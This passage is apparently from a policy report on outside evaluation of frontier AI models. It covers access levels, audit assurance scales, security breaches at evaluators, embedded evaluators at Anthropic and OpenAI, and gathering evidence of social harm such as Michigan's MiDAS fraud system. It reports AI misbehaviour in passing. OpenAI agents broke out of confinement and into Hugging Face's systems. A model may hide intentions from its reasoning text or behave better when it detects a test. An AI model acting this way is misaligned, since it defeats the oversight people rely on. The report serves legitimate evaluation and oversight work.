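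Social-harm testers rarely need the helpful-only version, but it would be useful for them to be able to switch the filters off. Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot fails in 0.5 conversations per 1,000 with its filters on and 5 per 1,000 with them off. A company that built a companion app on the same model without those filters might expose its users to roughly the higher rate.

### The model's reasoning

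Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the public product may hide this text or show only a summary. The full text, known as the chain of thought, helps testers tell a refusal from a lack of ability. It can also contain remarks by the model that it appears to be in a test. Developers have reason to guard this text, as *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists it among the outputs that a rival could collect to train an imitation. Even so, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided the raw reasoning text of their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*.

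If a teenager asked about "a friend", the reasoning text might show whether the chatbot missed the hint or recognised it and still answered badly. The developer would fix those two faults differently. But the testing body can count failures without the text, and it shouldn't assume that the text accurately records how the model reached its reply.

### Inside the model

A model works by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. With grey-box access, testers can read these probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated runs, which would help with some bias tests. Suppose a hiring model answers "yes" to a certain CV 30% of the time. After 100 runs, the tester's estimate still has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and the tester then has to do the same for the same CV under a different name. Reading the probabilities gives both figures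 in two queries. (This works only if the model answers straight away, because a model that reasons first may reason differently each time.)

White-box access adds the activations, the values inside the model as it processes a message. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to conservative or liberal users. A black-box tester can only look for pandering in the model's replies, while a white-box tester could also check whether a simple program can work out the user's politics from the activations. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics, although a better program might still succeed. White-box testers can also retrain the model to find out whether it still has harmful abilities that safety training seemed to remove.

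This level of access is the riskiest for developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, and that deeper access could help someone reconstruct parts of the model itself. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box methods on a closed model, so most evidence of the methods' value comes from models that anyone can download. A social-harm tester can usually do without this access until black-box tests have found a problem that nobody can explain.

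### Training records and internal documents

For social harms, a developer's records are often more useful than its model weights. Casper and colleagues note that testers know which biases to look for if they learn that an unrepresentative group supplied or rated the training examples. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

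Charnock and colleagues sort the useful information into training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures. A developer can disclose a little of each, such as a list of excluded topics or a yes-or-no statement about its test results, or it can hand over detailed data and full transcripts. The teenage-user body would want the chatbot's standing instructions for teenage accounts, the developer's own results on self-harm, and information about who judged the replies used in training. Sharing the instructions would do the developer little harm, but the rest could reveal its methods to competitors or, if the results were bad, help people who are suing it.

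### What METR learned from Anthropic's documents

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 model sabotaging work in a way that led to a later catastrophe. One of its main arguments was that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records what an outsider could learn by checking that argument. The review began on 20 August and covers the version that METR received on 26 October. Anthropic shared four sets of existing papers:

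- the full report, without redactions
- a draft review of it by Anthropic's own stress-testing team
- sample data from earlier alignment tests
- the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a certain danger threshold for autonomy

Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about an early checkpoint that Apollo had tested.

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one in writing with a short explanation. Several concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's reasoning text, for example by penalising the model for writing about deception. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

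The correction weakened one of Anthropic's arguments. If training has taught a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning text, innocent-looking text is weaker evidence that the model has no such intentions. METR classed this as a significant issue and only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, partly because of the model's limited abilities.

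Test messages alone could hardly have exposed the mistake, because it was about what had happened during training. METR found it with help from Anthropic, which went back to its records and reported something that hurt its own case. A less candid company could have repeated its first answer. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models, which mattered for judging how capable Opus 4 was.

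The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of the issues in the draft.

### Interviews with staff

Interviews can show whether a company follows the plans in its documents. METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies but was too little evidence to confirm much.

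Interviews take up employees' time. They also give the company less control over what outsiders hear, which is why they are valuable. For instance, one interviewee admitted to Reuel and colleagues that developers play down bias, which is franker than a company report is likely to be. The teenage-user body can measure failures without interviews, but interviews might reveal whether the developer knew about the failures and who decided to release the chatbot anyway.

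### Two scales of access and assurance

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels:

- *AL1* is black-box access with basic information and at least 20 business days. It includes checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning text and a switch for the filters.
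- *AL2* adds the model's output probabilities, the ability to fine-tune it, and detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests.
- *AL3* adds activations, a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days.

They match these levels to the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", though they accept that others may read the Code differently. They consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach today.

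Time is a separate part of their scheme because deeper access does little for testers who have no time to use it. They report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be about a company. The AAL numbers don't correspond to those on Charnock and colleagues' scale, since AAL-1 includes some internal scores that Charnock and colleagues reserve for higher levels.

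| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, reasoning text, a filter switch, some internal information | Standard tests found no serious problem in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
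| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

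Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. By their criteria, METR's review of Anthropic falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because METR had the documents but not the interviews or the means to check the computing figures. They also suggest that auditors could start now to count a refusal of access against a company unless it has a good reason.

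Both scales suit safety testing better than social harms. Charnock and colleagues have no category for records of how people use a product. A study of teenagers' wellbeing would need those records far more than the model's activations. An AAL-4 audit could establish that a company had hidden nothing without showing whether its teenage users were worse off.

### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, sets out its members' position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights, and to prove that they can handle secrets before they receive any. Requiring this proof is fair, but the limit on information is harder to apply because testers often can't tell what is necessary until they have seen some of it. METR, for example, asked its most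 productive question only after reading Anthropic's first answer.

Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, consulted 39 experts and rated the dangers of each type of access. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest, because an intruder could alter the model's behaviour for every later user. They rate sending messages to a model and seeing evaluation results as the least risky overall, but rate the danger of accidental exposure as high for evaluation results. They describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

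Their most worrying example is a real leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But Meta had handed out copies of the model, and evaluators can do most of their work without one. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another. Hurel and colleagues' own examples include a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about its AI data centres.

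### Break-ins at an evaluator

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole an access key for public models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. A researcher had kept the key on a personal server, where a faulty app exposed it to the internet. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so many tokens. The developer had also supplied the credits free, so METR received no bill and had no spending limit on the key.

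In May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to reach frontier models. At about the same time, a fault in its public transcript viewer made unpublished test data accessible, including some sensitive model outputs stored in the wrong database. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes that no attacker reached sensitive information in either incident. It already had a recognised security certification at the time, and has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

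A model under test can also reach websites it wasn't meant to visit. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity tests, describes a model that ended up on a different website with a similar name and found login details that someone had posted publicly. Irregular found no evidence of leaked customer data. It wants evaluators to agree on standards for internet access during pre-release tests.

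### Secure rooms, staged access and need-to-know rules

These risks justify controlling access, but not refusing it. Testers can work in a secure room at the developer's premises, on the developer's machines, so the model never leaves. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Some developers went further in 2026 and let evaluators work inside the company. Testers can also work remotely, by running their analysis on the developer's servers and receiving only the results.

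Secure rooms should protect testers as well, because a developer that can see the test questions can train its next model to pass the test. A secure enclave is computer hardware that can keep the model hidden from the tester and the questions hidden from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, though only on small systems that weren't in public use.

With staged access, testers receive more access only when they need it. Casper and colleagues describe a scheme in which testers first develop their tests on a mock model that they can fully examine, then submit them to be run on the real one. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting access to the agreed task and having credentials expire automatically when the work ends.

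Need-to-know rules limit what any one person can leak. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing that model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing meeting title on the screen outside a conference room, or telling someone which models METR *doesn't* have. Need-to-know rules also prevent colleagues outside the group from checking the work. METR at first limited Anthropic's risk report to a small team, but later got permission to share it with the rest of its core staff.

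The teenage-user body would hold few of a developer's secrets, but its panel members' accounts of being suicidal are at least as sensitive. It could apply similar rules to these accounts by storing them under codenames, showing them only to the people who write the test messages, and deleting them once the messages are written.

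## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

Even with staged access and a secure room, outside testers see only what the company chose in advance to show them. An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and people, so they can investigate things that nobody thought to include beforehand. The first placements were METR's three-week attacks on the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. One METR employee worked alone at Anthropic, and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, took part at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises exposed several new vulnerabilities.

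### Why testing a finished model can come too late

Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before the public did. METR argued in January 2025 that this was inadequate for managing the risks, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out why. Companies use their own models internally, often long before release, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for example by tampering with the model that will replace it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms, and testers cannot check these by sending the model messages. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

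The argument became urgent in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research says tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That is probably right, but embedded evaluators might have missed it too. OpenAI's own staff had fuller access than any evaluator is likely to get. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026), a Fortune article openly hostile to OpenAI, says the staff had already caught the agents breaking out of their confinement and still failed to monitor the agents' reasoning. Apollo Research also had an interest in its conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

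For social harms, the timing problem is often the reverse. A test of the finished model may come too early, because nobody can tell on release day whether a chatbot will leave its teenage users more isolated six months later. An evaluator inside the company would still be useful, because the company has complaints and usage records, and may have minutes of the meeting where staff decided how strongly to design the chatbot to keep people talking.

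### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its rivals. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called employee-like access "a great idea".

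Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which cites similar calls by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Besides its rules on ownership and payment, the letter has several conditions about what happens once evaluators are inside:

- They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' sensitive data needs protection.
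- The company may redact their findings only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
- They should be able to speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter.
- They need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

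On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas it wants safety assessors to examine and seven principles it wants them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was to partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. The commitment is also much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's promise, because a company could meet it by signing up an evaluator and showing them very little.

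### The agreements side by side

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six people, with company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. The work had begun on 12 August, before Amodei's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

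The table compares the terms. A dash means that there is no confirmed information.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; first assessment took eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | On-site staff for six weeks from early December | Researchers who study models' internal workings |
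| What they may see | Internal tools and systems, much as the in-house risk team does; staff interviews | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved employees | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | A handful of models with raw reasoning text, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety-case documents | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
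| Who approves staff | — | — | — | OpenAI, which may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | — |
| Who pays | No payment; Anthropic gives free tokens | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | METR takes no money from AI companies | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, any non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
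| What they can't publish | Whatever Anthropic redacts | What employees tell them, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | — | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | —; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Where disputes go | — | OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments | OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments | A contact at OpenAI, then executives and a board committee | OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments |

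Six people with access may not all work full time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at Anthropic at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks. If all six of Apollo Research's people work full time for their four months, they will put in more than 100 person-weeks.

### What METR got out of Anthropic

METR's ordinary pre-release tests are a useful baseline. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. It also had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

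METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was very uncertain about both figures, and would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The main index behind the estimate put the rate at 1.9 times the old one for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

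To choose between those explanations, readers would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason here, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would come close to telling other developers how to do the same. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

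Anthropic had wider powers under the older terms. For a review published on 20 October, it could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis, yet it removed far more. This will probably happen again elsewhere, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a right to redact "non-public information" covers almost all the evidence.

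METR used its freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had not conceded. The disagreement is mild, but it concerns a threshold Anthropic set for itself, and METR needed private data to form a view on it.

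### How far OpenAI's terms fall short of the pledge

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot will give Transluce staff information that outside evaluators have not generally had, but that this is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Altman had promised such access in almost exactly those words in September. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept its promise under the White House accord but has not kept Altman's, which seems right. Mowshowitz also says people should be glad the pilots are happening, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to run them.

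In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

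The limits on publication matter as much as the missing Slack account. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The case for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks arise in internal models before release, and the public will learn nothing about those models from Transluce's pilot. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive a complete, unredacted version of the results.

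Apollo Research's staff may speak freely with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. Requiring attestation has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be wrong or repeat gossip. The approved list is harder to defend, because an engineer who isn't on it and has noticed something alarming can't discuss it with the evaluator without OpenAI finding out.

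OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but a company that wanted to keep out a known critic could probably cite confidentiality. If executives don't resolve a dispute, Transluce can take it directly to the board committee. This is better than appealing to the manager who made the decision, but the committee is still part of OpenAI.

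Goodfire differs from the other evaluators because its main task is to help monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to call it an independent assessment.

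Time is also short, because the six weeks from early December include Christmas and run into January. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its report on the pilot while it negotiates access for the broader assessment.

### The dismissed researchers

Two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord, the company dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Koch, who reports both sides' statements in Fortune, does not say which evaluator this was, but METR was among the organisations that investigated the break-in.

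OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny it, and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive email, which she could still access because of an IT error at OpenAI, and reported it within minutes. Balesni, the lead author of the 2024 paper on safety cases for scheming, had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. He says the explanation he got was that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

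OpenAI has repeated its claim without publishing further evidence, according to Koch, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and not every disclosure to an evaluator is proper. But whoever was at fault, an employee who has read about the case will hesitate to tell an evaluator anything that isn't clearly allowed. OpenAI's protocols, published about six weeks later, include rules for discussions between employees and assessors. Clear rules protect staff from being dismissed over a misunderstanding, but if they send every unplanned conversation through the company, they also remove much of the reason for placing evaluators inside it.

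### Consent, small teams and missing evidence

Gyges had already criticised the idea in September, four days after Altman endorsed it. The comparison with bank supervisors is the weakest part of Amodei's pledge. Supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR is there with Anthropic's permission, and its staff know that Anthropic can withdraw it. Gyges points out that Anthropic could have signed a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight.

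The published terms don't resolve this. The claim was Amodei's, not METR's. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR declined the title of auditor, disclaimed "meaningful oversight or accountability" and gave its priority as developing the science of evaluations. An evaluator with that aim can do useful work with a company's consent, as long as nobody mistakes it for a regulator. A contract could still discourage eviction, for instance with a fixed term and a duty to publish the reasons for ending it early.

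Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. That is a good reason to doubt that METR could check everything Anthropic does, but size matters less for narrow questions. In the three-week attacks on the monitoring systems, one or two people found weaknesses that the companies' own staff had missed.

METR's staff already had friends at AI companies, and working alongside company staff for months would probably bring the two groups closer. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which at least addresses the gap in AEF-1 about past and future jobs. Rotating the team would also help, although each new group would need weeks to learn how the company works.

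The evaluators' main reply to these criticisms is that they can tell readers about the limits on their work. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research calls its version "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something an employee said, Apollo Research can report the refusal. These rights matter a lot because a company that declines a request, such as one for its monitoring records, has to expect evaluators to publish the refusal. After several such reports, readers could compare companies by what they withheld.

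They don't replace the evidence, though. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that outside scientists can form their own view and judge the evaluators. If only the verdict is public, nobody can distinguish a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, says METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close to this ideal, even though METR did not share its prompts or code. By the same standard, METR's assessment of Anthropic two months later fell further short. Readers know roughly what kind of important evidence is missing, but they can't tell whether it would have made them more worried or less.

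Cotra's second, more basic doubt is whether evaluators should be verifying claims at all. Cotra thinks companies' claims about the loss of control over AI are too vague to confirm or refute, so evaluators should investigate open questions, as scientists do. Apollo Research has instead built its pilot around four precise claims. Both approaches can work, but Cotra's fits social harms better because developers make so few claims about them. Evaluators could still investigate, for example, what a company knows about its teenage users.

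### What the first pilots left out

OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. That focus excludes discrimination, privacy, children's wellbeing and most of what customers do with the products. Transluce's work comes closest to covering these harms, since it will look at how well OpenAI's tests capture manipulation by a model. Transluce also works on child safety and has published an evaluation of chatbots' behaviour on mental health, so it has the interest and skill to cover more of them. At Anthropic, METR studied the speed of AI research, and SecureBio specialises in biosecurity.

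The open letter is broader, and calls for embedded evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm and companies' deployment practices. Its signatories include Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, Rumman Chowdhury and Mitch Prinstein, a professor who co-directs a centre on technology and brain development. A social-harm body could therefore cite the letter when asking a company to host its evaluators, and the signed agreements when asking for particular terms.

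### What a social-harm body could ask for

Several clauses would transfer to the teenage-user body with little change. The body would ask for the conversations that the developer's own monitors flagged for self-harm, the internal tests on self-harm and the standing instructions for teenage accounts, instead of records of misaligned behaviour. It should copy Transluce's rights to publish a list of refused requests and to give the board an unredacted report. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models would hardly restrict the body if applied to it, because teenagers use the released product.

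An organisation testing for ethical and social harms could reasonably demand better redaction terms than METR got. Anthropic justified redaction by saying the evidence could speed up its competitors, but learning how often a chatbot discouraged a 15-year-old from calling a crisis line won't help a rival build a stronger model. The company's lawyers would worry about lawsuits instead. The contract should therefore include Apollo Research's rule that an unfavourable finding is not grounds for redaction, and state that failure rates can't be redacted.

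The body should gladly accept OpenAI's wish for time to fix problems before findings are published. If a certain phrasing gets a chatbot to describe suicide methods, publishing that phrasing before the company has fixed the problem would be reckless. But the delay needs a fixed limit, perhaps 30 days for most findings, and the report should give the failure rates before and after the fix.

For this question, the body would need to interview different staff: those who run the teenage accounts, answer complaints and set the targets for how long users stay. They are unlikely to be on a list drawn up for alignment research. The body should ask to choose whom it interviews, and for a written promise that no employee will face retaliation for answering its questions.

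Staff approval could be a problem, because a developer would surely refuse to admit a parent who is suing it. But only the psychiatrist and an engineer would need to work at the company. The panel members could write test messages from outside and help to interpret whatever the pair is allowed to bring back. At the illustrative salaries used earlier, two people for six weeks would cost about $46,000. A placement like Apollo Research's, with six people for four months, would cost $400,000 and take three-quarters of the body's staff away from other work.

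The letter exempts customers' sensitive data from evaluators' access. This is sensible when evaluators are studying a model's behaviour in training, but copying the exemption unchanged would seriously hamper a social-harm body such as the teenage-user one, whose main evidence is customers' conversations. Strangers still shouldn't browse the private messages of suicidal children, so the body would have to negotiate limited access. For example, the developer's staff could run searches designed by the psychiatrist and hand over only the counts and a small sample of anonymised conversations.

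## Finding evidence of social harm in use

The conversations that the teenage-user body would want from the developer are an example of what Kalkar and colleagues call downstream information, which is evidence of what happens when people use a system. Upstream information covers how the developer built and tested the system. Testers can have complete access to a model and still have no downstream information.

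A case from Michigan shows why third-party testing organisations need evidence of harm from systems in use. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using software called MiDAS to detect fraud by benefit claimants. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' filings and federal databases. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire through an online account. The state's auditor general later reviewed more than 22,000 of the resulting fraud decisions and found that 93% involved no fraud.

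A test of the software alone could have missed these errors. MiDAS might have flagged every discrepancy correctly, but a discrepancy can be an honest mistake, and people who have stopped claiming benefits may never open the questionnaire. To find the errors, somebody had to compare the decisions with what the claimants had actually done.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | When nobody has it |
|---|---|---|
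| Logs of conversations or decisions | The developer for its own app; the deployer or its software supplier for other products | The product deletes them, or doesn't record which version of the system was running |
| Complaints and incident records | Customer service teams, regulators, crisis lines, lawyers | People don't complain, or don't know that AI was involved |
| Outcomes by group | Employers, hospitals, schools, public agencies | The organisation doesn't record ethnicity or disability, or loses touch with people it turned away |
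| Staff members' accounts | Employees of the deployer and the developer | Nobody asks them before they leave |
| Users' accounts | Users and their families | Nobody asks, or the people worst affected can't answer |

Kalkar and colleagues point out that organisations often don't collect downstream information, even when a developer runs its own product. Developers can count conversations. For example, in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But a chat log ends when the user closes the app, so it doesn't show whether a teenager then told a parent about suicidal thoughts.

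### Agreement with a deployer

The most direct way to get this evidence is to ask the organisation that uses the system. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports an independent audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions. The auditors compared demographic groups at each stage of the recruitment process and over time.

Data of this kind can show where a disparity arises. Suppose a program recommends men and women at the same rate, but caseworkers overrule it more often when it recommends a woman. A test of the program alone would not detect the disparity, but the agency's records would show it arising in the caseworkers' decisions. Audits using such data are still rare in the public sector. *Applied and Filtered* mentions research on Germany's employment service that used real administrative data, but its models were never in use.

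The obvious weakness is that the deployer can refuse, and a deployer that expects bad results has good reason to. A deployer can also agree but then turn out not to control its own data, as happened in Michigan.

### The Michigan audits

Kalkar and colleagues recount the case from research by Escher, Banovic and Green (2026). The Michigan agency relied on developers at its software supplier, FAST Enterprises, to handle data requests. When the auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete data on time, which hampered later audits. A state auditor has far more authority than a small nonprofit, but its authority over the agency was of limited use when the agency had to ask its supplier for the data.

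In a reply to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) blamed its ageing system and "vendor dependence" for its difficulty in making necessary changes. Relations with the auditors were poor by then. The agency's director, Julia Dale, said in January 2023 that it had spent 19 months supplying them with information. Michigan Public (2023) reported that she also accused them of changing the scope of their work and penalising the agency for not providing data it was still working through. These statements don't show that FAST caused those particular gaps. But the agency had already chosen Deloitte to build a $78 million replacement, and the agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) lists easier access to its own data among the benefits.

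Claimants' lawyers had more success getting evidence. A federal lawsuit against the contractors who designed and installed MiDAS produced the most extensive record among the three cases that *Barriers to Evidence* describes, because parties to an American lawsuit can demand documents from each other. The suit ended in 2023 with a $180,000 settlement for four people, and a separate class action against the agency ended in 2024 with $20 million for about 3,000 claimants. Lawsuits can therefore produce evidence that auditors can't get, but these two didn't end until a decade after the software went live.

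A better contract would be much quicker. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* recommends that public bodies' contracts with suppliers guarantee access to documentation, change logs and incident reports. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and legally require developers to share upstream information with whoever evaluates a deployed system. A public agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the supplier still wants the sale. An outside tester can't rewrite the contract, but it can ask to read the data clause before starting a six-month audit.

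### A legal right to data

Companies that share data voluntarily can stop doing so. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X ended its free data service for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Boutopoulou, who works for a British taskforce on data access, asks who will be able to check whether Meta's newly agreed protections for teenagers work.

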